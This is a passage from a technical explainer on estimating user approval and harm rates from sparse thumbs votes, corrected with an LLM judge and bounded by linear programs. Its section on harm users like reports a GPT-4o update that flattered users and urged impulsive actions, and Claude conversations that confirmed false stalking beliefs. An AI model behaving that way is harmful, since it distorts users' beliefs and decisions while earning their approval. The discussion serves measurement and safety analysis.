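The operator can't determine the right value of ρ from votes and verdicts, so they have to justify their choice on other grounds. It may be more useful to find the largest violation at which a conclusion still holds. In this example, the conclusion that most users approve holds up to a radius of 0.62, at which the odds are off by a factor of almost 1.9. The conclusion that at least 80% approve holds only up to a radius of 0.12.

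A radius that is too small can produce a misleadingly narrow range that excludes the true approval rate. In the example with thankful users, ρ = 0.288 gives a range of 62.0% to 77.9%, but true approval is 85%. Pleased users in that example vote only half as often when the judge labelled their output bad as pleased users do overall, so the true population satisfies the constraints only if ρ is at least 0.70. The four-grade example needs a radius of about 0.57, which gives a range of 64.5% to 94.0%.

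Bücker applies a similar analysis to the bank's existing customers, but relaxes the missing-at-random assumption instead of the exclusion assumption. Nine coefficients in the repayment model had looked statistically significant among accepted applicants. When Bücker allowed good risks to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad risks with the same records, only one of the nine was still clearly positive or negative at the 95% confidence level.

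### What the data can refute

A direct test of exclusion would compare the judge's verdicts for voters and silent users who share an opinion. *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (2023) points out that this is impossible in general, because the test requires the missing opinions. The observed votes and verdicts can still contradict exclusion.

The simplest contradiction is a program with no valid solution, as in the earlier case where the judge labels 85% of silent users' outputs good. In that case, the relaxed program has no solution until ρ reaches 0.288, which shows how large the violation must be. Smaller violations may go unnoticed, because the program has a solution whenever the judge labels between 30% and 80% of those outputs good.

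Extra verdicts make the test stricter. A judge that scores outputs from 1 to 5 gives five equations for the two unknowns of thumbs voting, and if exclusion fails, those equations will often have no common solution. Asking the judge several yes-or-no questions can also expose a violation. In the example with thankful users, the original question gives an approval rate of 70.8%, while asking whether the answer did what the user asked gives 85%. With 7,900 votes, sampling error would rarely separate the two estimates by more than about 3 points, so the two questions can't both satisfy exclusion.

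The equations hold exactly in the whole population but only approximately in a sample, so the operator has to allow for sampling error before drawing any conclusion. Chen and colleagues warn that even small errors can make the equations inconsistent, especially when some of the judge's questions nearly duplicate others.

A conflict too large to be sampling error shows that an assumption is false, but not which one. The operator in the example can't tell from the counts whether to believe 70.8% or 85%. Estimates can also conflict when exclusion holds. In the case where indifferent users never voted, true approval was 50%, but the judge's original question gave an estimate of 71%. Asking whether each answer fully solved the problem would have given 56%, if the operator again assumed that everyone was either pleased or displeased. Both questions satisfied exclusion within each of the three opinions,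 and the estimates conflicted because the equations left out indifferent users.

Agreement between two questions is weaker evidence than conflict. If a thankful tone makes a favorable verdict more likely on both questions, both could give 70.8% and be wrong. The counts from the example with thankful users fit a product with 70.8% approval and no violation as well as they fit the true one. Agreement is stronger evidence when the questions would probably fail for different reasons, such as when one is about the user's reaction and the other is about whether the code ran.

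Chen and colleagues could test exclusion directly because their experiments had a rating for every conversation and simulated which users responded. They checked whether the verdict was related to responding among conversations with the same rating. They caution that passing this test doesn't establish that exclusion holds exactly. When few conversations have a given rating, the test can easily miss a real violation.

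## How much error comes from having few votes?

An operator with a few thousand votes can only estimate the identification intervals, because rates in the sample differ by chance from rates in the whole population. More data would reduce this sampling error, and unlimited data would eliminate it, but neither would narrow the identification intervals themselves.

In the million-output example, the worst-case bounds of 0.34% and 99.55% have almost no sampling error. Another million outputs would typically move either bound by about 0.01 percentage points. With two opinions, the judge's correction gives a single answer, 85%, but it has more sampling error because the operator has to estimate the judge's error rates from only 7,900 votes.

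### The margin of error with two opinions

The correction estimates silent users' approval from three rates: the share of their outputs that the judge labels good (g), its true-positive rate (a) and its false-positive rate (b). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula that combines the sampling errors of all three:

variance = [g(1−g)/n + p² × a(1−a)/ups + (1−p)² × b(1−b)/downs] / (a − b)²

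Here n is the number of silent users and p is their approval rate, 85.3%. With g = 72.67%, a = 80% and b = 30%, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.0000002, 0.0000343 and 0.0000010. Dividing their sum by 0.5² gives 0.000142. The square root of that is a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±2.3 points. The table repeats the calculation with fewer votes and a less relevant judge:

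| Approved outputs labelled good | Disapproved outputs labelled good | Votes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 7,900 | ±2.3 points |
| 80% | 30% | 790 | ±7.4 points |
| 55% | 45% | 7,900 | ±14 points |
| 55% | 45% | 790 | ±46 points |

Nearly all of the error in the original example comes from the thumbs-up term. Most silent users are pleased, so a mistake in estimating how the judge rates pleased users' outputs affects most of the total. Another 1,000 thumbs-up would reduce the margin to ±2.1 points, while another 1,000 thumbs-down would barely change it. The silent users' term adds so little error that the operator could run the judge on a random 10,000 of their outputs, instead of all 992,100, and still have a margin of ±2.9.

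An estimate with a smaller margin of error can still be far from the truth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that another method, *prediction-powered inference*, has less sampling error than this correction in large samples. That method calculates the difference between the judge's average verdict and the average true label in a labelled sample, then subtracts it from the judge's average verdict on the other outputs. The proof assumes that the labelled sample was chosen at random, but voters are not a random sample. In the million-output example, the method would estimate an approval rate of 64%, with a margin of ±1.1 points, when the true rate is 85%.

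### Effective sample size

An operator who knew the vote probabilities could weight each vote by the number of outputs it represents. A thumbs-up would count for 250 outputs and a thumbs-down for 33. Uneven weights waste information, because a few extra heavy votes can shift the total a lot. A standard measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative. Bücker shows that with n outputs it approaches:

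effective sample size = n / E(R/π²)

In the example, E(R/π²) is 0.85/0.004 + 0.15/0.03, or 217.5, so a million outputs give about as much information as 4,600 randomly labelled ones. This is a rule of thumb for approval, because it ignores the connection between the weights and the opinions. The effective sample size can never exceed the number of voters, and equals it only if everyone is equally likely to vote. The loss can be much greater than in this example. The German bank had repayment records for 4,000 borrowers, but after weighting by its fitted model, the effective sample size was 154.

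The 4,600 does not depend on the judge, since it treats the vote probabilities as known. In practice, the operator has to infer them from the verdicts, which loses more information. About 900 randomly chosen users would give a margin of ±2.3 points if all of them answered. With the judge that labels 55% and 45% of outputs good, the same 7,900 votes provide only as much information as about 24 such users.

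### Two meanings of "weak"

Bücker proves that the standard error grows in inverse proportion to relevance. In the example, cutting the gap between the judge's two rates from 50 points to 10 makes the error five times as large. The margin grows slightly more than fivefold because rates near 50% are harder to measure precisely. The operator would need about 300,000 votes to get back to ±2.3 points.

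Bücker calls a judge like this a weak shadow variable. Chen and colleagues use "weak" differently, for a shadow variable that may fail completeness, such as the judge in the three-button example, which leaves a range of possible approval rates no matter how many votes come in.

Very low relevance also makes the usual margin of error unreliable, because the correction divides by the gap between the judge's two rates, which might be zero. It is safer to test every possible approval rate separately and keep those that the data don't reject. For each approval rate, the operator calculates how many silent users' outputs the judge should have labelled good and compares this with the actual count, allowing for sampling error. If the judge's rates were 50.5% and 49.5%, and the counts were those expected from 7,900 votes, the test would correctly reject no approval rate.

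Bücker simulated a continuous outcome and used both approaches to estimate how strongly response depended on it. With 8,000 observations and a relevance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value 90.5% of the time. The test-based ranges contained it 95.3% of the time, but only 7% of them had a limit at both ends, compared with 89% at a relevance of 0.5.

### Sampling error at the ends of a range

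The three-button example has both kinds of uncertainty. With the judge's verdicts, the identification interval for approval runs from 28.2% to 71.0%. At each end, silent users hold only two of the three opinions, so the same variance formula applies. The 95% margin is ±2.2 points at the upper end and ±13 at the lower end. The lower end is less certain because it depends on the judge's rate for indifferent users, who cast only 700 votes, and because that rate is only 20 points from the rate for pleased users. Ten times as much data would reduce the margins to ±0.7 and ±4.1 points, but the ends would still be 43 points apart.

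An operator can design such a range to contain either the entire identification interval or just the true approval rate 95% of the time. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that the second goal allows a narrower range. Covering the entire interval means guarding against an error at either end, so each end gets a margin of 1.96 standard errors. But the true rate can't be close to both ends of a wide interval. If it is near the lower end, an error at the upper end won't exclude it, so a margin of 1.645 standard errors at each end is enough. In the three-button example, the range is 15.1% to 73.1% if it must cover the entire interval, and 17.2% to 72.8% if it must cover only the true rate.

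The smaller margin fails when the interval is very narrow, because the truth is then close to both ends. At zero width, as in the two-opinion example, an interval with this margin would cover the truth only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore raise the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96 as the interval narrows. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result relies on the unstated assumption that the estimate of the interval's width becomes extremely accurate as the width approaches zero. This assumption holds for worst-case bounds, whose width is the share of users who didn't vote, but it may not hold when the width depends on a judge's estimated error rates.

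An operator who wants to know the approval rate usually needs only a range that covers the true rate. Covering the whole interval makes more sense if colleagues will later add their own assumptions, since these could imply any value inside it. A range that covers the whole interval 95% of the time also covers the true rate at least that often.

### Why the sample program can fail

These margins assume that small errors in the counts cause only small errors in the ends of the range, which isn't always true of linear programs. Suppose the operator of the three-button assistant adds the uninformative question from earlier, whose yes rates are each exactly 10 points below the rates of good verdicts. The range should stay at 28.2% to 71.0%.

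In a sample, the rates will almost never differ by exactly 10 points. If the judge answers yes for 353 of the 700 neutral votes instead of the expected 350, and every other count among the million verdicts is as expected, the new equation can hold only if no silent user is indifferent. The program then reports a single approval rate of 71.0% instead of a 43-point range. If the three extra yeses occur among the thumbs-up instead, the program has no valid solution.

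Budanova and Mbakop (2026) point out in *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* that the probability of the linear program having no solution need not fall to zero as the sample grows. When a solution exists, it need not approach the true end of the interval, even with more data.

The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper handled this by loosening the equations, a method it called *set expansion*. The method found the smallest mismatch that any solution could achieve, then allowed every equation to be off by that amount plus a tolerance. The program always had a solution, but the operator had to choose the tolerance. Typical choices are log n/√n and log log n/√n, which for a million outputs are 1.4% and 0.26% of all outputs. In the two-opinion example, the larger tolerance would give a range of 85% ± 2.8 points and the smaller one 85% ± 0.5 points. Ordinary sampling error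 is ±2.3 points in that example, so the range from the smaller tolerance would often miss the true value.

### Putting a price on mismatches

The revised version by Chen and colleagues replaces the tolerance with a penalty. Let U be the share of outputs with a thumbs-up. The lower end for approval becomes:

lowest approval = U + min { U × w(1) + K × Σ_f |Σ_y α(f,y) × w(y) − β(f)| }, with every w(y) between 0 and K

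The equations no longer have to hold exactly, but every mismatch carries a penalty of K times its size. The limits on each w(y), the number of silent users per voter, prevent enormous values. This program always has a solution, and its optimal value changes only gradually with the counts. To find the upper end, the operator maximises and subtracts the penalty.

If K is large enough, the penalty doesn't change the answer in the full population. Violating an equation can lower the estimate of approval by at most a certain amount per unit of mismatch, so when K exceeds that amount, the penalty outweighs the reduction. In the two-opinion example, the amounts are 1.4 for good verdicts and 0.6 for bad ones, the same sizes as the points that earlier made the judge's errors cancel. K must also be at least as large as the values of w(y) in some optimal solution, or the box will exclude the right answer.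 But an unnecessarily large K makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

Chen and colleagues choose K by trying a list of increasing values. For each value, a second calculation searches for a solution inside the box and for evidence that no better solution exists. In the full population, the shortfall in that evidence is zero exactly when K is large enough. The operator uses the first K whose shortfall in the sample is below a small threshold.

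Rare votes require a much larger K than the paper's simulation did. The simulation needed a K of 10, because at least 20% of users responded, whatever their opinion. The million-output example has 249 silent users per thumbs-up, so K must be at least 249. With a million outputs, the simulation's list of K values stops at 75. An operator could use a longer list, since the theory restricts only how fast the values grow with sample size, but the simulation doesn't show how well the method would then work.

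### Subsampling instead of the bootstrap

The operator still needs a margin of error for each end of the range. A common method is the *bootstrap*, which draws many samples from the original data, with replacement and of the same size, and recalculates the estimate for each. *The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* (2025) shows that the bootstrap can fail for linear programs, even when they have solutions.

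The bootstrap can misstate the error when several solutions tie for the optimum. Suppose two products both have 50% approval, and an analyst estimates the higher of the two true rates by taking the higher sample rate. The estimate will be above 50% about three quarters of the time, because it falls below 50% only when both sample rates do. The bootstrap doesn't reproduce this lopsided error correctly, because one product is already ahead in the original sample and it draws new samples as if that lead were real.

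Chen and colleagues use *subsampling* instead. They draw many samples without replacement, each much smaller than the full data, recalculate the end of the range in each, and scale the variation across samples down to the full sample size. The noise in such small samples outweighs any lead that one tied solution has by chance in the full data, so different subsamples select different tied solutions, as fresh samples from the population would.

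Chen and colleagues tested this on the lower end of the interval, 3.893, in the simulated six-grade rating described earlier. That end has many ties, because the probability of a favourable verdict rises evenly over the first five grades and many mixtures of opinions give the same mean. They calculated upper and lower confidence limits for it, each meant to be correct 90% of the time. The bootstrap's upper limit was correct only 82% of the time and its lower limit 95%. Subsampling came close to 90% for both. With 300 repetitions, chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall of 8 points.

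Thumbs votes would be a harder test than the simulations because each subsample would contain far fewer votes. In the largest simulation, which had a million users, each subsample of 5,000 had at least 1,000 ratings. Chen and colleagues suggest n^(2/3) as one possible subsample size, which is 10,000 for a million outputs. In the three-button example, a subsample of that size would contain about 82 votes. Only seven of them would be neutral, which is far too few to measure how the judge treats indifferent users.

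Chen and colleagues prove that subsampling has the right coverage for any fixed population once the sample is large enough, but the sample size needed may differ greatly between populations. Budanova and Mbakop note that the proof doesn't establish coverage over many populations at once, and that without further assumptions, no method can generally guarantee this and still give informative ranges. They construct a method that does both when the analyst knows limits on the unknowns in advance. Such limits may be available for votes, since the unknowns can be rewritten as the shares of silent users with each opinion, which can't exceed 1. The method requires a difficult optimisation for every bootstrap sample, and they present it mainly as proof that such a guarantee is possible.

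## How have the bounds performed in tests?

Checking a range for average opinion requires knowing everyone's opinion, so researchers usually start with complete data and hide some of it. Chen and colleagues did this in both versions of their paper, using simulated ratings and 3,300 customer-service dialogues. In the February 2026 version, they tested set expansion, which loosens the equations by a tolerance. In the revision, they tested the penalty method that replaced it. All of their tests estimate a mean rating, not an approval rate.

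### A simulated five-point rating

The February version starts with invented users who rate a product from 1 to 5, with a true mean of 3.0. Users who would give ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respond with probabilities of 30%, 10%, 5%, 70% and 95%, respectively. About 37% of users respond, and their ratings average roughly 4.1 rather than the true 3.0 because satisfied users respond much more often. The worst-case bounds on the true mean are 2.15 and 4.64.

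Chen and colleagues then added one of two simulated judges, both of which satisfy the exclusion restriction by construction. One judge satisfies completeness, so the bounds shrink to exactly 3.0 even though its scores are inaccurate. They average 2.85 for users who would give a 1 and 4.38 for users who would give a 5. The other judge doesn't distinguish 1s from 2s or 4s from 5s, and leaves a range of 2.78 to 3.20, which is 83% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

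With samples of 1,000 to 10,000 users, the estimated ranges contained the true mean for both judges. Five standard methods that produce a single number all overestimated the mean. More data narrowed their confidence intervals without making the estimates more accurate, and the intervals settled outside the range of 2.78 to 3.20.

### Dialogues with random response rates

The dialogues come from JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, and belong to a public dataset that Sun and colleagues compiled in 2021. Human annotators read each dialogue and rated the customer's overall satisfaction:

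| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 2 | 144 | 725 | 2,287 | 142 |

The mean rating is 3.73. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge to predict each rating from the transcript. They tried four methods: asking directly, showing the model five rated examples, having it explain its reasoning first, and fine-tuning it on 30% of the data. Its predictions were off by about half a point on average. Fine-tuning didn't improve the results, and an operator couldn't easily copy that method because it used a random sample of ratings.

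In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers drew a new response probability between 10% and 90% for each of the five ratings and hid ratings accordingly, leaving about half of them on average. With the judge, the estimated ranges had mean widths of 0.25 to 0.37, depending on the prompting method, and contained the true mean in 98.4% to 99.7% of trials. Without the judge, the mean width was 1.46.

These widths depend partly on settings the researchers chose. The judge's scores technically satisfied completeness, so the width comes from the tolerance, which let each equation be off by 0.87% of all dialogues on top of the smallest achievable mismatch.

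The method also allowed at most 50 silent customers for each respondent who gave the same rating. This probably explains why the range without the judge was only 1.46 wide. When half the ratings on a five-point scale are missing, the worst-case bounds are 2.0 apart. Only two dialogues had a rating of 1, and even with 50 silent customers for each, 1s could make up at most 3% of the total, so the lower bound counts most of the missing ratings as 2s. Measured against the full 2.0, the judge narrowed the range by roughly 82% to 88%, rather than the 75% to 83% the paper reports.

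The limit of 50 did no harm in this experiment, because the average number of silent customers per respondent never exceeded nine. It would have excluded the true value in the million-output example, where votes are much rarer.

### Comparison with single-number estimates

To compare their ranges with methods that give a single number, Chen and colleagues used the midpoint of each range as an estimate. The table shows the average error in rating points, with the lowest and highest results across the four prompting methods:

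| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range with the judge | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Midpoint of the range without the judge | 0.14 |
| Average of the ratings received | 0.11 |
| Judge's score in place of each missing rating | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.09 |
| Pattern-mixture model | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Average of the judge's scores alone | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Heckman selection model | 0.95 to 1.24 |

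The pattern-mixture model fills in each missing rating with the average rating that respondents gave to dialogues to which the judge assigned the same score. This assumes that opinions are missing at random among dialogues with the same score. Heckman's model did badly because the experiment had no variable that affects whether people respond but not what they think.

The midpoint of the bounds had the smallest error with every prompting method. According to the paper, the best rival's error was two to three times as large, but the ratio was only 1.7 when the judge saw five examples. Even the plain average of the ratings received was off by only 0.11, because 69% of the dialogues had a rating of 4. Thumbs votes can be much more misleading, as in the million-output example.

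The design of the comparison also favours the bounds. Whether users responded depended only on their rating, so the exclusion restriction held exactly and the assumption behind most of the rival methods was false. A fairer comparison would include cases where opinions are missing at random and the exclusion restriction fails.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, show how much a method's success depends on its assumption holding. They paired real people's survey answers with a language model's predictions of them, then hid some of the answers. Their correction assumes that answers are missing at random given the model's prediction and the respondent's recorded characteristics. When they hid answers so that this assumption held, 94.7% to 96.7% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average. When the chance of a response depended on the answer itself,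 at most 4.2% did, and estimates on a 0-to-100 scale of feelings about American political parties were off by more than 5 points.

Bücker ran a simulation designed so that exclusion holds and response depends on the outcome. Estimates from the observed outcomes alone had a typical error of 0.50 with either 500 or 8,000 observations. A correction based on a shadow variable with a relevance of 0.5 had a typical error of 0.09 with 500 observations and 0.03 with 8,000. At a relevance of 0.05, the error was 0.42 with 500 observations and still 0.28 with 8,000, and the calculation failed in about a quarter of the runs with 500. A valid but barely relevant judge may therefore be of little practical use.

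### Simulated customers who choose whether to respond

For the revision, Chen and colleagues replaced the random response rates with simulated customers. They paired each JD.com dialogue with a randomly chosen persona from Twin-2K-500, a dataset describing about 2,000 people. A language model played that person, gave the probability that they would leave a rating, and decided whether they left one. Chen and colleagues ran the simulation separately with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4-20-Reasoning.

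GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4-20-Reasoning served as judges, which made nine pairings of judge and simulator. Each judge answered twelve prompts from the viewpoint of the persona, a typical customer, or a service auditor. Nine prompts asked for a score from 1 to 5 for the overall interaction, how far the customer's goal was met, or how well the system handled the request. The other three, one for each viewpoint, asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the issue was resolved. For each of the 108 combinations of prompt and pairing, the researchers drew 100 new sets of responses from the stated probabilities.

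The bounds had a mean width of 0.23 with the judge and 2.05 without it, a reduction of 89%. The width without the judge implies that about 49% of the simulated customers responded. The midpoint had an average error of 0.06. In every pairing, its error was at least 26% lower than that of the best competing method, though the comparison no longer included prediction-powered inference.

The yes-or-no questions gave the narrowest ranges:

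| What the judge was asked | Mean width |
|---|---|
| Whether the issue was resolved (yes or no) | 0.162 |
| Overall rating (1 to 5) | 0.196 |
| Quality of handling (1 to 5) | 0.264 |
| How far the goal was met (1 to 5) | 0.307 |

This order is surprising because only the five-way scores could satisfy completeness. It probably arose because the five-way scores produced nearly redundant equations, which are hard to use with only about 1,600 ratings.

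The choice of judge affected the width of the bounds about as much as the question did. The mean width was 0.170 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.281 with GPT-5.4-mini, even though GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts correlated more strongly with the ratings. An operator therefore can't choose the best judge by correlation alone.

### Did the judges satisfy exclusion?

The researchers ran the direct test of exclusion described earlier, which compares dialogues with the same rating, and also measured the size of any violation. For each rating, they calculated the average response probability for each verdict and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. They then averaged these gaps over the ratings.

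| Model simulating responses | Tests that did not reject exclusion | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83% | 4.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 1.7 points |
| Grok-4-20-Reasoning | 89% | 2.9 points |

These percentages correspond to 27 rejections in 108 tests. If exclusion had always held, chance would have produced only about five rejections, so it almost certainly failed in some combinations. The choice of judge made less difference. Depending on the judge, 72% to 78% of tests did not reject exclusion. Averaged over the simulators and judges, the gap was below 4.5 points for every prompt.

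GPT-5.4-mini produced both the smallest gap and the most rejections, possibly because the tests used the simulated customers' decisions while the gaps used their stated probabilities. A language model's decisions need not match the probabilities it states. The ranges, which had a mean width of 0.23, were also calculated from responses drawn from those probabilities, so the rejections don't directly show that exclusion failed in the data used for the ranges.

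The design also removed one likely cause of violations, habits that affect both what users write and whether they vote, as in the example of thankful users. The researchers chose each persona at random, and it had no effect on the dialogue, so a judge that read only the dialogue couldn't pick up the habits of the persona deciding whether to vote. A judge could pick up such habits from real users' dialogue, so real violations may well be larger.

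### Did the ranges contain the true mean?

The revision reports how often its confidence limits were correct in the six-grade simulation, but not for the dialogues. The averages suggest that the ranges missed the true mean more often than in the February experiment. A range contains the true mean when its midpoint is off by less than half the range's width. In February, half the width averaged 0.13 to 0.19, and the typical error was 0.03 to 0.05. In the revision, half the width was about 0.12, and the typical error was 0.06.

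As a rough estimate, about 87% of the ranges would contain the true mean if the errors were normally distributed around zero and every range had the average width. For GPT-4.1-mini, the judge with the narrowest ranges, the figure would be 77%. The actual figures could be higher if the largest errors came with the widest ranges. Subsampling would also add a margin for sampling error, which these widths don't include.

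It is hard to say which question or judge did best without coverage figures, because a range that is too narrow looks better when only widths are compared, even if it excludes the true value.

### From hidden ratings to real votes

In both dialogue experiments, the "true" opinions came from annotators who read the transcript, not from the customers. The annotators could disagree. Three of them gave overall ratings of 4, 5 and 3 to a conversation in which a customer cancelled several orders. More importantly, the judge and the annotators read the same text, while a real customer may also know things outside it, such as whether the refund arrived. So the judge's verdicts are probably more closely related to the annotators' ratings than they would be to the customers' own.

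The simulated customers also may not accurately predict who votes. According to Tigre and Souto, the people in Twin-2K-500 are Americans, so the experiment asked models playing Americans whether they would rate conversations that Chinese shoppers had. Tigre and Souto also compared the answers of language models imitating these participants with the participants' own answers. The rank correlation was 0.86 for decisions about buying products at given prices, but only about 0.39 for a well-known test of reasoning errors. A model that imitates people well in one task therefore won't necessarily do so in another, such as deciding whether to leave a rating.

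The simulated customers responded about half the time, whereas users of the deployed assistants discussed earlier voted on between 0.6% and about 7% of outputs. If only 1% of the JD.com customers had responded, the experiment would have had 33 ratings, including only one or two 2s and one or two 5s. An operator with that response rate would need about 160,000 dialogues to collect as many ratings as the experiment did. Even then, the range would probably be wider, because 99% of opinions would be missing instead of half.

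A low vote rate also changes what the measured gaps mean. Chen and colleagues suggest using the gaps to estimate the size of violations in a sensitivity analysis. When half of all customers respond, a 4.5-point gap could mean that 47.75% respond after one verdict and 52.25% after another. A sensitivity radius ρ of about 0.09 would allow for that difference. In the two-opinion example, a radius of 0.1 gave an approval rate between 80.8% and 89.3%.

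The 4.5-point gap can't simply be carried over to a case where only 1% vote, because it would exceed the entire vote rate. At that rate, much smaller gaps can widen the range more. For example, if pleased users voted on 0.5% of outputs with one verdict and 1.5% of outputs with another, the gap would be just one point, but the radius would have to be at least 0.55. A radius of 0.5 already gave a range of 60.3% to 99.55%.

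Only two dialogues had a rating of 1, so the data contain almost no information about the least satisfied customers. In about 30% of the February trials, neither of these dialogues' ratings would have remained. Even counting both as 4s would have changed the mean by less than 0.002. The experiments therefore didn't test what happens when a large group never votes, as in the earlier example where indifferent users had no button.

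A narrow range for the mean rating doesn't imply a narrow range for approval either, as the three-button example showed. If an operator counted ratings of 4 and 5 as approval, the true share in these dialogues would be 74%. The widths for the mean rating, 0.16 to 0.37, don't determine how closely the method could recover that share.

Neither version of the paper compares the bounds with opinions collected later from real users who hadn't voted. The test of a Bayesian correction on UltraFeedback used simulated votes, and Tigre and Souto also chose which answers to hide. These experiments can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real voters and nonvoters satisfy those assumptions.

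## Can votes bound the rate of harm?

A thumbs-down records that a user disliked an output. Operators also want to know how often their product does harm, and users don't always dislike the outputs that harm them. Three rates are easy to confuse:

- The *disapproval rate* is the share of outputs that their users dislike.
- The *reportable rate* is the share that users would report as harmful if every user answered the question.
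- The *expert harm rate* is the share that is harmful by an expert or legal standard, whether or not the user notices.

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The user is grateful and clicks thumbs-up. That output counts towards the expert harm rate but not towards the other two. A clumsy birthday poem that gets a thumbs-down counts only towards the disapproval rate.

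Votes are direct evidence only about disapproval, so the earlier bounds apply only to the disapproval rate. Even if an operator knew that exactly 85% of users approved, they could conclude nothing about the expert harm rate without assuming something about how harm and approval are related. There is good evidence against the natural assumption that people always dislike what harms them.

### Harm that users like

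One example is the April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which flattered users. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a possible safety problem, partly because of the risks to users' mental health.

OpenAI used thumbs votes both to train the update, as an extra reward signal, and to test it. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which it looks at votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users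 seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

We can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the votes, because OpenAI changed several things at once. But the A/B test was a poor way to catch the problem, since users who enjoy agreeable answers tend to favour a more agreeable model.

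*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, compared votes on Claude conversations in general with votes on those with "disempowerment potential", which could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or take over personal decisions. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that coordinated groups were stalking them, or wrote every message they sent to a romantic interest. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline.

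The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. Users who had sent messages that Claude drafted often expressed regret, and their thumbs-up share was below the baseline. The share remained above the baseline for users who had adopted false beliefs, most of whom still held those beliefs. This is what we would expect if people vote against harm only once they recognise it. However, the low share for regretted actions is partly due to the method, because the classifier relied on expressions of regret to find such cases.

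These votes are also selective. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns that voters may not be representative and that the data probably over-represent notably good or bad conversations. If 80% of votes are positive overall and 85% are positive in disempowering conversations, the whole difference could arise because κ, the ratio of displeased to pleased users' vote probabilities, is about 30% lower in those conversations. It might be lower, for example, because voting on Claude.ai shares the full conversation with Anthropic, and a user who regrets an embarrassing exchange may not want to share it.

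The comparison shows that many people who vote on disempowering conversations click thumbs-up, which is enough to rule out using thumbs-down to detect harm. But only some users vote, so we can't conclude that users in general prefer these conversations.

### What users would report

An operator could instead count reports of harm. Frik and colleagues found that feedback forms in generative AI products always had options for problems such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes for harm, bias or offensive content. Some forms placed these options below the top level, and some products had a "Report" button elsewhere. Users may not know that the company wants to hear about harm, so they may report less of it than they notice.

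A relative or friend may notice the harm when the user does not, but they cannot vote on the chatbot's output. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm linked to chatbots, and 90 of them were second-hand accounts.

Once the operator has removed accidental and malicious reports, the rest still give a minimum for the reportable rate. If a product has 1,000,000 outputs and users file 40 genuine reports, the reportable rate is at least 0.004%.

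A judge may provide a maximum. Suppose it flags 12,000 outputs as harmful, including 32 of the 40 that users reported. Under the exclusion restriction, it also flags 80% of the outputs that users consider harmful but don't report. If w is the number of unreported cases for each reported one, those cases can't account for more flags than the judge gave to unreported outputs:

32 × w ≤ 11,968

So w is at most 374, and users would report at most 40 × 375 = 15,000 outputs, or 1.5%. The limit rises to about 1.8% after allowing for sampling error in the 80%, which comes from only 40 reports.

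The judge can't raise the minimum because users have no way to report that an output was harmless. Without such reports, the operator can't measure how often the judge flags harmless outputs, so every flag on an unreported output could be a false alarm. Indifferent users who never vote cause the same problem.

The maximum could also be too low, because people probably report blatant harm more readily than subtle harm, and a judge probably recognises blatant harm more easily too. If the judge flagged only 40% of the unreported cases, there could be about 30,000 unreported cases, or 3% of outputs.

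### Why votes can't correct a judge of harm

Using votes to correct a judge's mistakes estimates the disapproval rate, even if the judge is asked whether each output is harmful, because the correction estimates whatever the votes record. It therefore doesn't give the expert harm rate. In the original million-output example, the equations would still give 15%, the disapproval rate, if the judge's answers about harm were related to approval and satisfied the exclusion restriction. Asking about harm would change the precision of that estimate.

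The labels have to record harm itself. Experts could review the outputs that users reported, and the cases they confirmed would set a minimum for the expert harm rate. But those cases can't show how well the judge detects harm that users don't notice. Chen and colleagues require every outcome to have some chance of being recorded, and unnoticed harm has no chance of being reported. If a judge recognised 80% of insults, which users notice, and 10% of subtle medical errors, which they don't, confirmed reports would reveal only the 80%.

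*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty at Pinterest. Users underreport harms, and some don't report violating content because they were looking for it. Pinterest uses random samples to estimate how many views go to violating content, and these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

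### One harmful output in a thousand

Even a very good judge has trouble when harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones:

| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

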